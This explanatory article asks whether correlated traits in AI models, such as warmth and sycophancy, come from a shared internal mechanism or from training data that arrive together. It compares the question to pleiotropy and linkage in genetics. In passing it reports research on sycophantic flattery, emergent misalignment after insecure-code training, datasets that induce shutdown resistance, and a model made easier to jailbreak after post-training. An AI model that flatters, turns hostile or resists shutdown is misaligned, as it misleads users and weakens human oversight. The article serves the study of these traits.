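# Shared mechanisms and co-occurrence as causes of correlated traits in AI models

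## What does it mean for two AI traits to be correlated, and why does the cause matter?

The traits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are often correlated, which means that they vary together, whatever the reason. A version that sounds warmer may also flatter more, and models that score well on academic questions usually score well on office tasks too. A stranger example is that a model trained to write insecure code can turn hostile in conversations that have nothing to do with code, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment.

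Two traits may be correlated because of a shared mechanism, meaning that some structure inside the model affects both. They may also be correlated because of co-occurrence, meaning that each trait has its own cause and the two causes arrived together, in the same training data or the same product release. Geneticists draw a similar line between pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, and linkage, where offspring inherit separate genes together. Either cause can produce the same correlation, so a developer who wants to keep one trait and remove the other needs to know which cause is responsible.

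### Scoring a trait

A trait is a measurable tendency of a model, such as how often it flatters, refuses a request or solves a certain kind of problem. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers measure a trait over many replies. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a set of prompts and a rubric that describes the behaviour. They sample the model's answers, and a second language model scores each one 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it shows the behaviour. The trait's score is the average over all prompts and answers. If the second model gives only a yes or a no, that average is called an expression rate. For example, a model that flatters in 30 answers out of 100 has a flattery rate of 30%.

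The way traits are measured can create a correlation by itself. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire written for humans. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from a habit of answering toward one end of the scale regardless of the question, compared with 9–16% for humans. So two questionnaires with most items scored in the same direction could give correlated results across models even if the traits they measure were unrelated. Scoring free-text answers avoids this problem, but the judge can confuse one trait with another. The rubric in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) partly as excessive praise and validation, so a judge could easily give a merely kind reply some points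 for sycophancy.

### Where traits come from

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and command of language. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it example answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

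*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this sequence in unusual detail. The team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more in an intermediate stage that used more carefully selected text. Each stage started from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) produced by the previous one. Every version trained from a checkpoint starts with that checkpoint's traits.

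For post-training, the team made five specialist copies of this model: for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. It then merged their weights into one model. Anyone who compared the models before and after would see several abilities improve at once, although each improvement came from a training run of its own. That is co-occurrence, at least in origin. (Merged weights might still come to share some structure, and benchmark scores would not reveal it.)

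### Looking inside the model

As a model processes each token, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations, which change while the model's weights stay fixed. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space can represent a property of the text or of the coming answer. A simple way to find a direction for flattery is to average the activations over answers that flatter and subtract the average over answers that do not.

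Researchers can intervene on a direction by steering or ablation. Steering adds the direction to the model's activations as it runs: h′ = h + αd, where h is the activation, d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Ablation removes or disables something to see what depends on it. For a direction of length one, the formula is h′ = h − (d·h)d, which removes the part of the activation that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged.

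Sparse autoencoders can find many candidate directions without researchers choosing a trait first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature, which researchers try to label by examining the texts on which it becomes active, and these labels need testing. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that a successful edit does not prove that the model normally works that way. In one case, the edit changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using. Ablating a feature can also make it look less important than it is, because a backup route can hide its importance.

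These tools can test for a coupling, a causal tie inside one model where an intervention aimed at one trait also changes the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a coupling between two habits that are both often called sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user excessively. If one mechanism produced both, steering either should change both. Instead, steering along the praise direction increased praise but left false agreement almost unchanged, and the two directions were nearly at right angles. The main experiments used only simple arithmetic and factual questions, though the separation also held in freer, multi-turn conversations.

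Warmth and sycophancy seem harder to separate. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions such as happiness and calm in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the positive ones reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Instructions can have a similar side effect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with a prompt to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but failures to give users deserved validation increased. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased those failures in two of four models. This is a coupling by the definition above, but it is weaker evidence of a single shared mechanism than steering provides, because a prompt can affect many parts of a model at once.

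### Three places to find a correlation

Researchers usually measure correlation with a coefficient, r, that runs from −1 (one trait falls in exact proportion as the other rises) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). What r means depends on what they compared.

One way to look for a correlation is to compare answers from a single model. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had each of 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured how agreeable each character was and how often it endorsed users' opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, more agreeable characters tended to endorse users' opinions more often (r = 0.87), while in GPT-OSS 20B they tended to do so less often (r = −0.48). Each model's weights stayed fixed, so differences in training between versions cannot explain the correlation within a model. An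 internal feature for agreeableness could explain it, and so could the character descriptions, if those that asked for kindness also tended to ask for an aversion to conflict.

Another approach is to compare fine-tuned versions of one base model, which share a starting checkpoint but differ in the added data. Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 small datasets that induce a chosen behaviour without appearing to. The datasets cover eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, and the researchers note that a dataset found for one behaviour can induce others too. Several traits can therefore change after one round of training. As before, the data may have changed something the behaviours share, or may have encouraged each behaviour separately.

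Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, controlled the data more tightly. They took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the original models on cold rewrites of the same conversations instead, and error rates stayed about the same or fell. Training for warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore made the models more sycophantic. But the tests measured only the models' answers, so they could not show whether both traits depend on one internal feature or whether the warm rewrites also taught some deference.

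The comparison most people see, between successive releases, is the hardest to interpret because companies change so much at once. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, but this may partly reflect release date rather than one general ability. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Later models are trained on newer data with better methods, which can raise many scores together without any shared mechanism.

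A high correlation can also easily arise by chance when there are only a few releases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini. Any other trait that happened to peak in the middle generation would correlate strongly with sycophancy. A correlation between releases also doesn't have to hold within each one. Warmth and flattery could both increase from one release to the next even if each model's warm answers were no more flattering than its cool ones.

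### Four versions of an invented chatbot

Suppose a company trains four versions of a chatbot from one checkpoint. It has a praise dataset, in which the replies compliment users' work, and a comfort dataset, in which the replies are kind and patient. It always adds the two in equal amounts.

| Version | Praise examples | Comfort examples | Flattery rate | Warmth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 30% |
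| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 18% | 42% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 32% | 48% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 40% | 60% |

The correlation between flattery and warmth is 0.97. We can compare two explanations for this. Let p and c be the amounts of praise and comfort data, each as a fraction of the full 3,000 examples.

With a shared mechanism, both datasets strengthen a single internal feature, something like eagerness to please, and contribute equally to its strength, s = (p + c)/2. The rate of flattery is then roughly 10 + 30s per cent, and the rate of warmth is roughly 30 + 30s per cent. With co-occurrence, the praise data affect only flattery, at 10 + 30p per cent, and the comfort data affect only warmth, at 30 + 30c per cent. In all four versions p equals c, so none received one dataset without the other. The two accounts therefore predict identical rates, and scoring the same versions more carefully would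 not distinguish between them.

Users complain about the flattery, so the company returns to the original checkpoint and trains a fifth version on all the comfort data and no praise data.

| Version 5, without the praise data | Flattery rate | Warmth rate |
|---|---|---|
| If one feature drives both traits | 25% | 45% |
| If each dataset drives its own trait | 10% | 60% |

If the datasets acted separately, flattery is back where it started and the warmth is intact. If one feature drives both traits, the company has removed half of the added flattery but also lost half of the added warmth. In that case, changing the proportions won't help, because every mixture of these two datasets leaves flattery 20 points below warmth. The company would need a different kind of intervention, perhaps new examples of replies that are both kind and frank.

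Developers do run tests like this. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes leaving out each of seven fine-tuning datasets in turn when training a small model, then adjusting the mixture based on which omissions did the most damage. Real datasets are less cleanly separated than the invented ones, though. If the compliments in the praise data were also kindly worded, removing them would lower both flattery and warmth even without a shared feature. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar unwanted effect, in which a model became easier to talk into breaking its safety rules after training on Dolci, a widely used collection of answer pairs with one answer marked as better. If flattery and warmth fell together, that would therefore be a reason to look inside the model and steer the suspected feature, but it would not be enough to show that the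 two traits share one.

A wrong guess about the cause can be harmful in either direction. A company that overlooks a shared mechanism may delete the praise data and release a colder chatbot than it intended. If it wrongly assumes a shared mechanism, it may keep the flattery for years because it believes the chatbot can't be warm without it.

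## How do geneticists tell pleiotropy from linkage?

The company in the invented chatbot example could tell its two explanations apart by training a version of the chatbot on only one of the two datasets. Geneticists can make a similar comparison because recombination during sexual reproduction gives offspring new combinations of their parents' genes. If separate genes cause two traits, some offspring will eventually inherit the gene for one trait without the gene for the other, which can't happen if a single gene causes both. So one test is to let a population mate at random for several generations and see whether the correlation persists.

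The result can be hard to interpret because genes close together on a chromosome may take hundreds of generations to separate. A population's mating habits can also rebuild a correlation as fast as recombination breaks it up.

### Genetic correlation

Poor nutrition in childhood can reduce both height and IQ, so the two could vary together without any genetic connection. A genetic correlation measures how closely the genetic contributions to two traits vary together, which leaves out such environmental effects.

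The standard calculation assumes that each copy of a genetic variant changes a trait by a fixed amount. Suppose one variant at a given place in the genome, or locus, has frequency p and the alternative has frequency q = 1 − p. Each copy of the first variant adds a to trait X and b to trait Y. Every individual has two copies of the locus, so in a randomly mating population the number of copies of the first variant per individual has variance 2pq. *A Quadratically Regularized Functional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) uses this to give the locus's contribution to the variance of a single trait, 2pqa². By the same reasoning, its contribution to the covariance of X and Y (their correlation before rescaling) is 2pqab.

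Loci can also contribute in pairs. *Quantifying the common genetic variability of bacterial traits* (2023) expresses the whole genetic covariance as a matrix product. For organisms with two copies of each gene, multiplying it out gives two sums:

cov(X, Y) = Σ 2pᵢqᵢaᵢbᵢ + 2 Σ Dᵢⱼaᵢbⱼ

The sum on the left, over every locus i, is the part due to pleiotropy. A locus that affects only one trait adds nothing to it, because either a or b is zero. The sum on the right, over every ordered pair of different loci i and j, is the part due to linkage disequilibrium, the non-random association between variants at different loci. Each term is the product of one locus's effect on X, the other's effect on Y, and D, the strength of the association.

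D is the fraction of gametes (sperm or eggs) that carry both variants, minus the fraction that would carry both by chance. If half of all gametes carry each variant, 25% would carry both by chance. If the variants always occur together, 50% carry both, so D = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. D can differ from zero even when the two loci aren't close together on a chromosome. That closeness, which is linkage in the strict sense, mainly affects how long an association lasts.

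Dividing the covariance by the genetic standard deviations of both traits gives the genetic correlation, r_A. Suppose that half of all gametes carry a variant that adds 2 cm to a plant's height and 1 cm to the length of its leaves. The covariance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. Suppose instead that one variant adds the 2 cm of height, another adds the 1 cm of leaf, and the two always occur together. The pleiotropic sum is zero, but the disequilibrium sum is 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 1. The genetic correlation is also 1 in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by measuring the plants of that generation.

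### Selecting one trait and changing another

Breeders need the genetic correlation because it predicts side effects. If they select parents for trait X, the average of trait Y in the next generation changes by the correlated response:

CR_Y = i h_X h_Y r_A σ_PY

For example, a breeder might keep the heaviest 20% of a flock of sheep as parents and want to know how fleece weight will change.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
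|---|---|---|
| i | Selection intensity: how far the chosen parents' average body weight lies above the flock's, in standard deviations | 1.4 |
| h_X | Square root of the heritability of body weight, which is the share of its variance due to additive gene effects (here 0.25) | 0.5 |
| h_Y | Square root of the heritability of fleece weight (here 0.36) | 0.6 |
| r_A | Genetic correlation between body weight and fleece weight | 0.5 |
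| σ_PY | Standard deviation of fleece weight in the flock | 500 g |

The average fleece should therefore become 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 500 = 105 grams heavier in one generation, although the breeder never weighed a fleece.

The formula follows from a more general rule, Δz = Gβ, given in *The genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding* (Lande, 1984). The change in the trait averages, Δz, equals the table of genetic variances and covariances, G, multiplied by the strength of selection on each trait, β. When the breeder selects only on X, the strength of selection on X is i/σ_PX, so Y changes by the genetic covariance of X and Y times i/σ_PX. That covariance is r_A × h_Xσ_PX × h_Yσ_PY, so σ_PX cancels out.

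The formula does not include the cause of the correlation. The fleeces would gain 105 grams in the first generation whether the same genes affected both weights or separate genes happened to occur together. A breeder who kept selecting for many generations might notice a difference, because a pleiotropic gene would continue to affect both traits, while recombination would gradually break up the association between separate genes.

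### How fast recombination breaks up an association

Every individual has one set of genes from its mother and one from its father. The recombination rate between two loci, c, is the probability that a gamete carries the maternal variant at one locus and the paternal variant at the other. It is 0.5 for loci on different chromosomes and near zero for loci close together on the same chromosome.

Let x be the fraction of gametes that carry both variant A and variant B, and let p_A and p_B be the frequencies of the two variants. In the next generation, a share 1 − c of gametes pass on a pair from one set intact, and a fraction x of these carry both variants. The remaining share c combine a variant from the mother's side with one from the father's. Under random mating the two sides are independent, so a fraction p_A p_B of these gametes carry both. The new frequency is

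x′ = (1 − c)x + c p_A p_B

Because D is x − p_A p_B, subtracting p_A p_B from both sides gives D′ = (1 − c)D. Each generation multiplies the association by 1 − c again, so after t generations

Dₜ = D₀(1 − c)ᵗ

| Recombination rate | Disequilibrium left after nine generations | Generations needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (different chromosomes) | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 69 |
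| 0.001 | 99% | 693 |

Suppose a genetic correlation of 0.6 comes entirely from disequilibrium. After nine generations of random mating, it would be almost zero if the genes were on different chromosomes, and about 0.23 if their recombination rate was 0.1. Researchers could detect either change. At a rate of 0.01, the correlation would still be 0.55, and few experiments are precise enough to distinguish that from 0.6. A nine-generation experiment can therefore rule out loose linkage as the main cause, but not tight linkage.

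### Wild radishes

Jeffrey Conner of Michigan State University published this test on wild radish in *Nature* in 2002. According to a news report on the paper, *Radish correlations and constraints* (2002), he studied six floral traits in a species whose plants must mate with other plants. Conner's *Evolution of floral morphology* describes two replicate populations of 300 plants each, which his team pollinated by hand in a greenhouse for nine generations. The correlations, averages and variances of the traits hardly changed, although the experiment had considerable power to detect a change. Conner concluded that pleiotropy caused the correlations.

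Hand-pollination was important because insects might have maintained the correlations. The filament is the stalk that holds up the pollen-bearing anther, and the corolla tube is the narrow lower part of the flower. Their relative lengths determine how far the anther sticks out. In at least one of three field seasons, plants with anthers in an intermediate position fathered the most offspring. Such selection favours matching lengths and could maintain disequilibrium between separate genes for the filament and the tube. Hand-pollination in the greenhouse removed this selection, so any disequilibrium between loosely linked genes should have decayed.

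Genes with a recombination rate of 0.01 would also have passed the test, since they would keep 91% of their association after nine generations. *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum*, a later description of the radish data, therefore attributes the correlation to "pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage". Pleiotropy still seems more likely. If many scattered genes affect each trait, linkage would require a good number of the genes for one trait to lie right beside genes for another by chance.

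Pleiotropy did not make the traits inseparable, however. In *Rapid independent trait evolution despite a strong pleiotropic genetic correlation*, Conner, Karoly and colleagues (2011) estimated the genetic correlation between filament and tube length at 0.85 ± 0.06, then selected for changes in their relative lengths. In one replicate, the difference between the two lengths grew by six standard deviations in nine generations, compared with unselected plants. The response was much slower than it would have been without the correlation. If two traits have equal genetic variances, a correlation of 0.85 leaves their difference with only 15% of the genetic variance it would have if they were uncorrelated, but selection can still act on that 15%.

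In white campion, similarly, researchers had evidence that pleiotropy contributed to the correlation between male and female flower size, yet a few generations of selection almost eliminated that correlation in one line. The example comes from a survey in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, which notes that few experiments have tried to separate the causes and that their results show no common pattern. Random mating and deliberate selection are therefore different tests. A correlation can survive random mating because the same genes affect both traits, and still weaken under selection because some variants affect one trait more than the other.

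### Brown mice and heavy mice

In mice, the evidence points toward linkage as the cause of a correlation between coat colour and body size. Researchers in the 1930s noticed that mice with the recessive coat-colour variants brown and dilute tended to be larger than other mice, and some suspected that the colour genes themselves affected growth. In *Coat colour in mouse populations selected for weight gain*, Hedrick (2013) tested this idea with data from breeding experiments that Ralph Comstock and colleagues ran between 1957 and 1976.

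Comstock's team crossed two inbred lines, one with both colour variants and one with neither. Disequilibrium was at its maximum at the start because each variant came with everything else on its line's chromosome. The team then selected for weight gain between 18 and 42 days of age, for 70 generations in one population and 45 in another. In the longer-running population, average weight gain nearly doubled, from 11.0 grams to a plateau of 20.4.

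The frequencies of the colour variants did not change steadily as weight increased. In the longer-running population, the frequency of brown fell from 0.5 to about 0.2 in ten generations and stayed near there. In the other population it also fell at first, then rose to nearly 0.7 by generation 36 and dropped to 0.26 by the end. Chance alone was unlikely to explain these changes, which averaged 0.053 per generation, compared with 0.037 in simulations with 60 parents and no selection. They look more like hitchhiking, in which a variant becomes more or less common because selection is acting on a gene near it.

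Hedrick also compared each variant's weight advantage in one generation with its change in frequency by the next. In the early generations, the variant associated with greater weight gain tended to become more common. This relationship weakened later for both variants in both populations. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.18 for dilute in the shorter experiment, and from 0.38 to 0.19 for brown in the longer one. Decaying linkage should produce this pattern, whereas a direct effect of the colour genes should have persisted. But each period contained only 18 to 36 generations, and none of the four declines is large enough alone to rule out chance.

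A comparison with other mice is more persuasive. Hedrick cites a 1993 experiment by Keightley and Bulfield, who started from different inbred lines and selected for large or small bodies over 20 generations. Brown reached a frequency of 0.65 in their large mice and fell to 0.09 in their small ones. In both of Comstock's populations, however, selection for weight gain left brown well below 0.5. If brown itself increased growth, it should have become more common in every population selected for large bodies or weight gain. Under linkage the direction can differ, because it depends on which growth genes lay near the colour gene in the founding lines.

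A later analysis of the Keightley and Bulfield data placed a growth gene about 10 centimorgans from dilute, which corresponds to a recombination rate of roughly 0.1. At that rate, only 3% of the initial disequilibrium remains after 33 generations. Hedrick concludes that linkage was more important than pleiotropy, but does not exclude some direct effect of the colour genes.

### Correlations that mating and selection maintain

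Researchers can't control human mating, and people's choice of partners can create associations even between genes on different chromosomes. Keller, Garver-Apgar and colleagues (2013), in *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ*, studied a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 between height and IQ. If tall people tend to have children with people who have high IQs, which is called cross-trait assortative mating, some children inherit variants that increase height from one parent and variants that increase IQ from the other. Recombination halves the association between unlinked genes in every generation, but the next generation of couples renews it.

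The study covered 7,905 twins, siblings and parents from 2,936 families. The correlation with a partner's height was 0.18 for women's IQ and 0.11 for men's IQ. Keller and colleagues built a model of how similar each type of relative should be in both traits, then removed possible causes one at a time. Removing either pleiotropy or the genetic effect of assortative mating made the model fit the data significantly worse.

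They estimated the genetic covariance at 0.08 in men and 0.15 in women, compared with 0.03 and 0.08 if couples had mated at random. Assortative mating therefore accounted for roughly 60% of the covariance in men and a little under half in women. The genetic correlations were 0.13 in men and 0.22 in women, according to a *Correction* (2014) to the original paper. These shares depend partly on why partners resemble each other. The researchers assumed that people choose partners for the traits themselves, which fitted better than assuming that couples are similar because they come from similar social backgrounds.

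Natural selection can also maintain a correlation if it favours individuals whose traits match. Lande calculated how strong this correlation could be without pleiotropy. In his model, separate genes control the two traits, mutation continually adds variation, and selection strongly favours matching values (0.9 out of a maximum of 1). With ten loci for each trait, free recombination and random mating, the genetic correlation settled at only 0.028. When each locus for one trait was completely linked to a locus for the other, the correlation reached 0.627. Very close inbreeding had the same effect, because an inbred individual's two sets of genes are so similar that exchanging pieces between them changes little.

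Lande's result supports Conner's reasoning about the radishes. If a genetic correlation stays stable for long enough without selection or assortative mating to maintain it, that is evidence of pleiotropy. But Lande warned that for genes with small effects, researchers usually can't distinguish pleiotropy from tight linkage. He expected groups of tightly linked loci to behave almost like a smaller number of pleiotropic loci.

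Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, found that this equivalence depends on how mutations occur. They simulated populations of 5,000 individuals for 50,000 generations, with selection for matching traits. Some populations had 120 loci that each affected both traits, while others had 120 pairs of completely linked loci, with one locus per trait in each pair.

| Type of mutation | Genetic correlation with pleiotropic loci | Genetic correlation with completely linked pairs |
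|---|---|---|
| Frequent, with small effects | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| Rare, with large effects | 0.610 | 0.032 |

One mutation at a pleiotropic locus can change both traits in a direction that selection favours. A linked pair needs two mutations, one at each locus, to produce the same combination. Such combinations arise often enough for selection to preserve them when mutations are frequent, but hardly ever when mutations are rare. Chebib and Guillaume consider rare mutations with large effects more realistic, so they expect strong, lasting correlations in nature to come mostly from pleiotropy. They add that selection can still maintain a correlation when many linked loci lie in a dense cluster. Their argument also concerns populations that have had thousands of generations to settle, so it has little bearing on a recent cross like Comstock's, where the breeders created the disequilibrium themselves.

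### When one trait causes the other

A gene can affect two traits by changing one, which then changes the other. Geneticists call this mediated pleiotropy. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* distinguishes it from biological pleiotropy, in which the gene directly affects each trait.

*Pleiotropy among Common Genetic Loci Identified for Cardiometabolic Disorders and C-Reactive Protein* reports 13 regions of the genome that appeared to affect both traits related to heart disease or metabolism and the level of C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. The researchers then adjusted for body mass index, cholesterol and a measure of long-term blood sugar. For six regions, the effect on C-reactive protein barely changed, which suggests biological pleiotropy. For variants near two genes, *FTO* and *TMEM18*, the effect shrank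 considerably, and body mass index accounted for most of it. These variants apparently influence body weight, which in turn influences the protein's level.

Such adjustments are only as accurate as the measurements they use. Body mass index, for instance, is a crude measure of body fat, so an effect that remains after adjusting for it might still act through fat that the index does not capture.

Yeast allows a neater test, because researchers can grow many genetically identical cells. These cells still differ slightly, and if two features vary together among them, genetic differences cannot be the reason. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* used these correlations as a baseline, then looked for genetic variants whose effects departed from it. The study found ample evidence of both mediated and direct pleiotropy.

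Random mating would not distinguish a gene that affects one trait through another from a gene that affects both separately, since recombination cannot break up either kind of pleiotropy. The difference matters when trying to change one of the traits. If weight drives C-reactive protein, losing weight should lower the protein regardless of a person's genes. If a gene affects the two separately, changing one may leave the other as it was.

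### Why DNA markers can mislead

Geneticists can't always tell from DNA data whether the same variant affects both traits, because most large genetic studies test markers, which are places where people's DNA commonly differs. A marker may predict a trait only because it lies near the variant responsible. *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits* describes how a marker can appear pleiotropic because it is in linkage disequilibrium with one variant that affects the first trait and another that affects the second, even though none of the three affects both traits.

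Chebib and Guillaume ran simulations with rare, large mutations and completely linked pairs of loci, where no locus affected both traits. In samples of 1,000 individuals, a joint test of the two traits flagged an average of 70 neutral markers. Such a test can flag a marker that is strongly associated with only one trait. When they tested each trait separately, an average of only 0.8 markers were significant for both.

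Separate tests were much less prone to false alarms, but they often missed real pleiotropy. In further simulations, the researchers tested the causal variants themselves, all of which affected both traits. Separate tests failed to detect both effects for 82% of these variants. Chebib and Guillaume suggest using the two approaches together.

Genetic markers are also little help in separating pleiotropy from assortative mating. *Common Genetic Variants Explain the Majority of the Correlation* used DNA from participants in the Generation Scotland study and found a moderate genetic correlation between height and intelligence. Its method could not determine how much of this came from pleiotropy and how much from people's choice of partners. Keller and colleagues could estimate the split because they had measured parents as well as children.

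Genetic covariance due to pleiotropy is easy to separate from covariance due to disequilibrium in a simulated population. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* measured the genetic covariance among 1,000 simulated individuals, shuffled the variants at random between them, and measured it again. Shuffling removes all disequilibrium, so the remaining covariance must be due to pleiotropy, and the lost covariance was due to disequilibrium. The method requires knowing the effect of every variant on both traits, which geneticists rarely know for a real population.

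### Very tight linkage

Linkage becomes harder to distinguish from pleiotropy as two loci get closer. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* gives the formula for a backcross, in which breeders mate a hybrid with one of its parent lines. If one locus controls each trait, the genetic correlation in the offspring is 1 − 2c, where c is the recombination rate, or the negative of that if the effects run in opposite directions. At a recombination rate of 0.1 the correlation is 0.8, and at 0.01 it is 0.98. At zero it is 1, the same as for a single pleiotropic locus.

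No realistic set of measurements could distinguish 0.98 from 1 with confidence. Researchers can instead look for a recombinant, an individual that inherited the variant for one trait without its usual partner. A single well-confirmed recombinant shows that the loci are separate, but finding none shows only that they are close. At a recombination rate of 0.0001, about one gamete in 10,000 would be recombinant. Nine generations of 300 radish plants involve only 5,400 gametes, so even if Conner's team had checked every plant in one replicate, they would more likely than not have found no recombinants.

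Chebib and Guillaume consider the extreme case of two neighbouring letters of DNA, each of which affects one trait. In principle, this still differs from one letter that affects both. If each letter mutates with a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is also the probability that a single pleiotropic letter changes both traits. The neighbouring letters would both have to mutate, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. But until a rare recombinant appears, or a mutation that changes only one of the traits, a breeder would see the two letters behave like a single gene with two effects.

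## What corresponds to pleiotropy, linkage and recombination in a neural network?

Neural networks have no genes, so the contrast between pleiotropy and linkage applies to them only as an analogy. They also have no natural counterpart to recombination, so AI researchers can't use it to test which correlations survive. But researchers can return to an exact copy of the starting checkpoint and choose what to add, which geneticists can rarely do.

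### What plays the part of the gene

Every model inherits the weights of the checkpoint it started from, so a single weight could be treated as the counterpart of a gene. But a typical weight contributes to many kinds of answers. Almost every weight would then be pleiotropic, and calling a correlation pleiotropic would convey very little information.

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a neural network that generates images. They note that most genetic variants are associated with several traits, yet breeders can shift one trait without changing the averages of the others. Breeding favours a combination of variants whose effects on the chosen trait add up, while their effects on other traits can cancel out. In some face-generating networks, researchers can likewise change a face's age without changing its expression. Two traits can therefore depend on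 the same weights and still be changed separately if they depend on different combinations of those weights.

Larger units give different answers:

| If the gene is... | Pleiotropy means... | Linkage means... |
|---|---|---|
| A weight | One weight affects both traits, as most do | Descendants inherit separate weights for each trait together |
| A feature | One feature affects both traits | One training run strengthened a separate feature for each trait |
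| A training example | One example changes both traits | One dataset contains separate examples for each trait |
| A dataset | Training on one dataset changes both traits | Every version received a separate dataset for each trait |

If the unit we treat as a gene is large enough, linkage counts as pleiotropy by definition. For example, if the company with the invented chatbot stored its praise and comfort data in one file and we treated that file as a gene, it would count as pleiotropic, even though anyone could split it in two.

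*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to families of AI models and proposes another unit, the convention, which is a way of answering a class of questions. For example, one model may answer a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" where another answers "1" or "2". Conventions help to predict whether two models will combine well, but Gilestro's table of matching terms has no entry for pleiotropy or linkage.

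The feature is probably the most useful unit for correlated traits, because a developer who wants to separate two traits needs to know whether one feature drives both. But researchers can disagree about what the features are. A calculation that uses the weights directly avoids this problem.

### What one training step does to a second trait

Suppose a developer trains a model on data for trait X. The loss on those data, L_X, is a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting them. Its gradient, ∇L_X, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A simple training step moves every weight in the opposite direction:

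θ′ = θ − η∇L_X

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Let Y be the score for another trait and ∇Y its gradient. If the step is small, the change in Y is roughly each weight's movement times its effect on Y, summed over all the weights:

ΔY ≈ ∇Y·(θ′ − θ) = −η ∇Y·∇L_X

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. If the inner product isn't zero, training on X changes Y even though the batch contains no data for Y. This is the first-order counterpart of pleiotropy, in which traits share a mechanism.

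Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the same relationship for the loss on a test example, to find out which training examples had influenced a prediction. They also showed how to divide up the effect of a mixed batch. The batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so if half the examples are for X and half for Y,

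ΔY ≈ −(η/2) ∇Y·∇L_X − (η/2) ∇Y·∇L_Y

The L_X term is the effect of the shared mechanism, and the L_Y term is the effect of Y's own data. If only Y's own data have an effect, the two traits change together because their data arrived together, which is co-occurrence.

For example, suppose a chatbot has only two weights and a learning rate of 0.001. Its flattery rate has the gradient (2, 1), and the loss on the praise data has the gradient (−2, −1). A step on the praise data raises the flattery rate by −0.001 × (2 × −2 + 1 × −1) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The effect of the comfort data depends on the network. Suppose the loss on the comfort data has the gradient (−3, 1) in network A and (1, −2) in network B.

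| Training batch | Change in flattery, network A | Change in flattery, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Praise data only | +0.50 points | +0.50 points |
| Half praise, half comfort | +0.50 points | +0.25 points |
| Comfort data only | +0.50 points | 0 |

In network B, training on the comfort data changes both weights, and flattery depends on both, but the effects on flattery cancel because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Someone who only counted the weights the traits share would wrongly conclude that the traits are coupled.

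This calculation has the same form as Lande's rule for selection, Δz = Gβ. If training pushes directly on several trait scores with strengths β, the scores change by ηKβ, where K is the table of inner products between the traits' gradients. But G combines the effects of pleiotropy and disequilibrium, while K describes only the network at one checkpoint. A developer who measured K accurately would therefore know something that a breeder can't learn from G.

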